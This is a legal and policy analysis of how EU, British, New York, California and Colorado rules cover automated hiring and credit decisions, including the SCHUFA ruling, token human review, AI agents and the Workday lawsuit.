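The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those inside products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Hiring software originally had until 2 August 2026. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards were late.

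The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls it misleading to say that the EU delayed the whole Act, since the amendments withdrew nothing already in force and added two bans. But the delayed duties are the ones that matter most to a job applicant. The delay may also last longer than 16 months in practice, because the duties will apply to a private employer's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the new date.

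Article 14 of the Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system requires. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Another article requires the organisation using the system to appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

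These instructions are better than "keep a human in the loop". But they concern what an overseer is able to do, and an employer could follow them without showing that its overseers catch any errors. Skitka's experiments suggest that knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it.

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is for systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. For example, a program that sorts applications by job title might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. The supplier judges whether its own product is exempt and must keep a written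 record of its reasons. The Commission's guidelines on the classification were still a draft in spring 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

### Decisions based "solely" on software

European law regulated automated decisions long before it regulated AI. A French law of 1978 barred companies and public bodies from making decisions about a person based solely on an automated profile. Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

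Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually insist that a human review the case, and can contest the result. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

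The word "solely" left it unclear whether the rule covered credit scores, since the agency that calculates a score doesn't refuse anyone a loan, and the bank that does refuse has human staff. The EU's Court of Justice answered that question in December 2023. After a bank turned her down, a German woman had asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, to explain her score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

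The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the agency's customer "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bad enough score led to refusal in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the agency had made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

The court considered what happens in practice, not just the official arrangement. If a bank's officer approves every suggested refusal, producing the score may itself count as the decision. The court did not specify what counts as "strongly", however. A bank that follows the score 99 times in 100 is presumably covered, but one that follows it 80 times in 100 could reasonably claim that its officers decide.

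### British and American wording

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This makes the scope slightly clearer, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets companies make most such decisions without one of the old exceptions, provided that they inform people, let them object and offer human review. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on automated decisions. In *DRCF*, a commentary on the British regulators' work, the law firm Ashurst expects the code to require noticeably more of companies.

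New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023. Its law applies to a score, classification or recommendation that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretion. The city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

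An employer covered by the law must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For software that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If 55 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women do, the women's "impact ratio" is 44 ÷ 55 = 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

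California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, narrowed its rules with each draft. The first, in 2023, covered any system that facilitated a human decision "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review. By the following March, the CPPA (2024) was proposing to cover a score that a reviewer used as "a primary factor". The final version covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means deciding "without human involvement", according to the definition quoted by Faegre Drinker. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

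The CPPA also deleted every reference to AI. When a critic worried that companies would then claim AI was exempt, the CPPA replied that its definition includes any technology that uses computation to replace people's decisions. Regulating decisions has the advantage of covering software whether or not it counts as AI. A definition like California's would cover Robodebt, but the EU's AI Act probably would not, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote.

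In September 2026 California enacted Senate Bill 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* reports. The new law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), although some lawyers' summaries give 1 January.

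In California, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone by relying solely on software. An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the output before using it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that finds a pattern of absence in an employee's timecards. A reviewer who finds in her file that she was on protected leave must discard the result.

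Requiring corroboration is stricter than requiring approval, because the reviewer has to find support for the output, not just have no objection to it. But he may use the same data as the program, which weakens the check. If he looks only at the timecards, he will find the same absences. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises a broader check that includes managers' evaluations, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses.

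Colorado has changed what its AI law regulates. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, much as the EU does, and required companies to take steps against discrimination. The state postponed the act from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and that April a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit was pending. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that applies to software used in "consequential decisions" about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and public services. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower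 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" a decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Software that only gives advice can therefore be covered, and adding a human reviewer does not exempt it. The bill exempts spam filters and product recommendations by name because so little depends on them.

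### One job and 400 applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. Software scores each CV from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A recruiter carefully reads the top 20, with the scores beside them, and invites eight people to interview. The employer's system rejects the other 380 automatically.

The applicant in 15th place lost to a person's judgement, at least in part. Nobody opened the file of the applicant in 212th place. Now suppose the employer changes its procedure so that the recruiter must click "reject" on every unsuccessful file, and she gets through them at nine seconds each. If the employer meets each law's other conditions, such as size and location, the answers are roughly these:

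| Rule | 212th, file never opened | 15th, file read carefully | 212th, nine-second click |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Probably not, unless the recruiter drew strongly on the score | Covered, if she can prove it |
| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Britain | Covered | Probably not | Covered, if she can prove it |
| New York City | Covered | Only if the score outweighed every other factor | Only if the score outweighed every other factor |
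| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if she can prove it |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome | Covered |

In the table, "she" is the rejected applicant. The laws treat an applicant whose file nobody opened the same way, except SB 947, which does not cover hiring. They differ most on the applicant ranked 15th. California's March 2024 draft might well have protected her too, if the score was a primary factor in the recruiter's choice, but the final rules do not.

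The answer under the AI Act is the same in every column because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and ranking applicants involves profiling them. If the ranking software uses a large language model, the model's developer has separate duties. Those duties would not apply to a small program trained only on CVs, although it could reject the same 380 people.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, the software's supplier may also be responsible in its own right if it calculates the scores and the employer draws strongly on them. The ruling concerned credit, but job applicants face the same problem when an employer doesn't know how a score works and the supplier won't explain it.

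### Reviewers in name only

Rejecting 380 people with a nine-second click each takes the recruiter 57 minutes, whereas reading each file for five minutes would take almost 32 hours. At $40 an hour, the employer pays $38 for the nominal review and would pay about $1,270 for a real one. If the click is enough to put the software outside a law's scope, the employer also saves the cost of complying with it.

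European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a token gesture does not count. California's three conditions serve the same purpose. Token review is hard to prove, because the rejected applicant sees only a letter and the employer can say that an experienced recruiter reviewed her file. If the employer's software logs how long each file stayed open and how often the recruiter departed from the ranking, a regulator could often use those records to tell whether the recruiter read the files or just approved the ranking.

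SB 947 has another gap because its main duties apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on software. A manager who treats the output as one factor among several does not have to corroborate it, and that manager is also the person best placed to say how much it influenced the decision.

New York City has the longest record of what employers do under a test of this kind. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the disclosures the city's law requires. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, each fewer than one for every 20 employers.

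The result does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover them because their recruiters have discretion. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish these cases from a violation. An employer whose audit shows a bad ratio has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture.

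Weak enforcement contributed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's regulator had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors looking at the same companies found at least 17 potential violations.

Under Colorado's wording, employers gain little by adding a nominal reviewer. The law separately lets a rejected person request a human review. The reviewer must consider the original evidence, have training and authority, and "not default to the system output". This is less like routine approval than like an appeal, where human review looked most promising. But the employer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and one with 380 rejected applicants might argue that a real review for everyone who asks would cost too much. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

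Because Colorado's law is worded broadly, an employer whose recruiters read every file carefully has nearly the same duties as one whose recruiters read none. The law therefore gives employers little reason to pay for careful reading before anyone complains.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

All these laws are easier to apply to a ranking program than to an agent. The camper's shopping agent has no high-risk purpose when it buys a stove. If an employer gives the same agent 400 CVs and tells it to arrange interviews with the best eight people, the agent is doing recruitment. Its supplier may not have intended this use, and may have prohibited it in the terms of use.

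The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties. An employer that did this by typing an instruction into a finished agent would have to document and test a system it did not build, which is the problem that led the EU to regulate models. The model's developer must give information to companies that build products on the model, but an employer that only uses a finished agent may not receive it.

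Colorado's law exempts chatbots and similar technology if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and the terms of use forbid such use. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank applicants seems to lose the exemption, because the employer intends that use. The law could still not apply to the chatbot's developer if the developer neither sold the product for that purpose nor knew about the employer's use.

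Laws that regulate decisions have a different problem, because an agent may exclude someone without ever making one large decision. It might skip files it can't open, email people about missing documents, drop those who don't reply within a day, and offer interview times to whoever answers first. Each step looks like office routine. But if ten such steps each remove a tenth of the remaining applicants, the share left at the end is:

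0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

About 260 of the 400 people would be out before the agent compared anyone's qualifications.

Some existing legal wording can cover this. In the SCHUFA case, the court said that a "decision" could include several acts that affect a person in different ways, so a court might treat the ten steps as one decision. Colorado exempts "routine scheduling" and "administrative routing" only if they don't materially influence who gets the job. In both places, someone would still have to reconstruct the steps from the logs.

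Ashurst describes a similar problem for the agent's own user, which British regulators call "action bundling". An agent may compare offers, accept a contract's terms and pay in one rapid sequence, so it is unclear what the user has agreed to. Ashurst also warns that an agent that gathers results from many websites could count as a search engine under Britain's Online Safety Act. Its supplier would then have to assess the risk that users encounter illegal content, a duty that does not depend on how much the agent may decide.

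The usual remedy, requiring a person's approval, also works badly for agents because nobody can meaningfully approve hundreds of small steps. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, gives fuller advice. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and data before using it, require approval at chosen checkpoints such as payments and permanent deletions, and check that the people giving approval are still paying attention.

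Singapore's framework comes closer than any of the three legal triggers to regulating autonomy itself, because it starts from what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can read CVs but can't send emails could not have dropped the people who failed to reply. But the framework is voluntary, and a list of irreversible actions would not obviously include skipping a file. A company would have to look for steps that seem harmless but cause harm together, as well as single dangerous ones.

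### Whether existing law is enough

The DRCF's four regulators maintain that existing law covers agents, and the White House report of 2016 said much the same about AI in general. Newsom wanted to see how California's recent rules worked before adding more. One argument for this view is that general laws last longer. The EU's draft AI Act was out of date within two years, and Colorado replaced its first AI act before it took effect. A law against discrimination applies to a recruiter, a scorecard or an agent without having to define the technology.

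A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows that such a law may apply to a software supplier. Derek Mobley said that employers using Workday's system had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in one case at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who does a job on another's behalf. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The rulings suggest that a supplier can't avoid such claims simply by calling its output a recommendation, though neither decided whether the software discriminated.

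The case also supports the argument for new rules. Mobley needed more than 100 rejections to notice a pattern, and it took well over a year of litigation to establish that he could sue the supplier. Existing law seldom requires a company to test a system before using it, so the first people it treats unfairly have to discover the fault themselves.

Agents add to the difficulty. Ashurst notes that one payment agent that committed fraud could involve all four British regulators at once, and saying that existing law applies does not settle which should act first.

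New rules, like old ones, can fail if nobody can check compliance. New York City wrote a law for hiring software that required audits and notices, and two years later state auditors were still finding violations that the city had missed. Lawmakers would address the main weakness of each approach by keeping general laws on discrimination and fraud and adding duties to test systems and preserve records, provided that a regulator has the staff to read those records.
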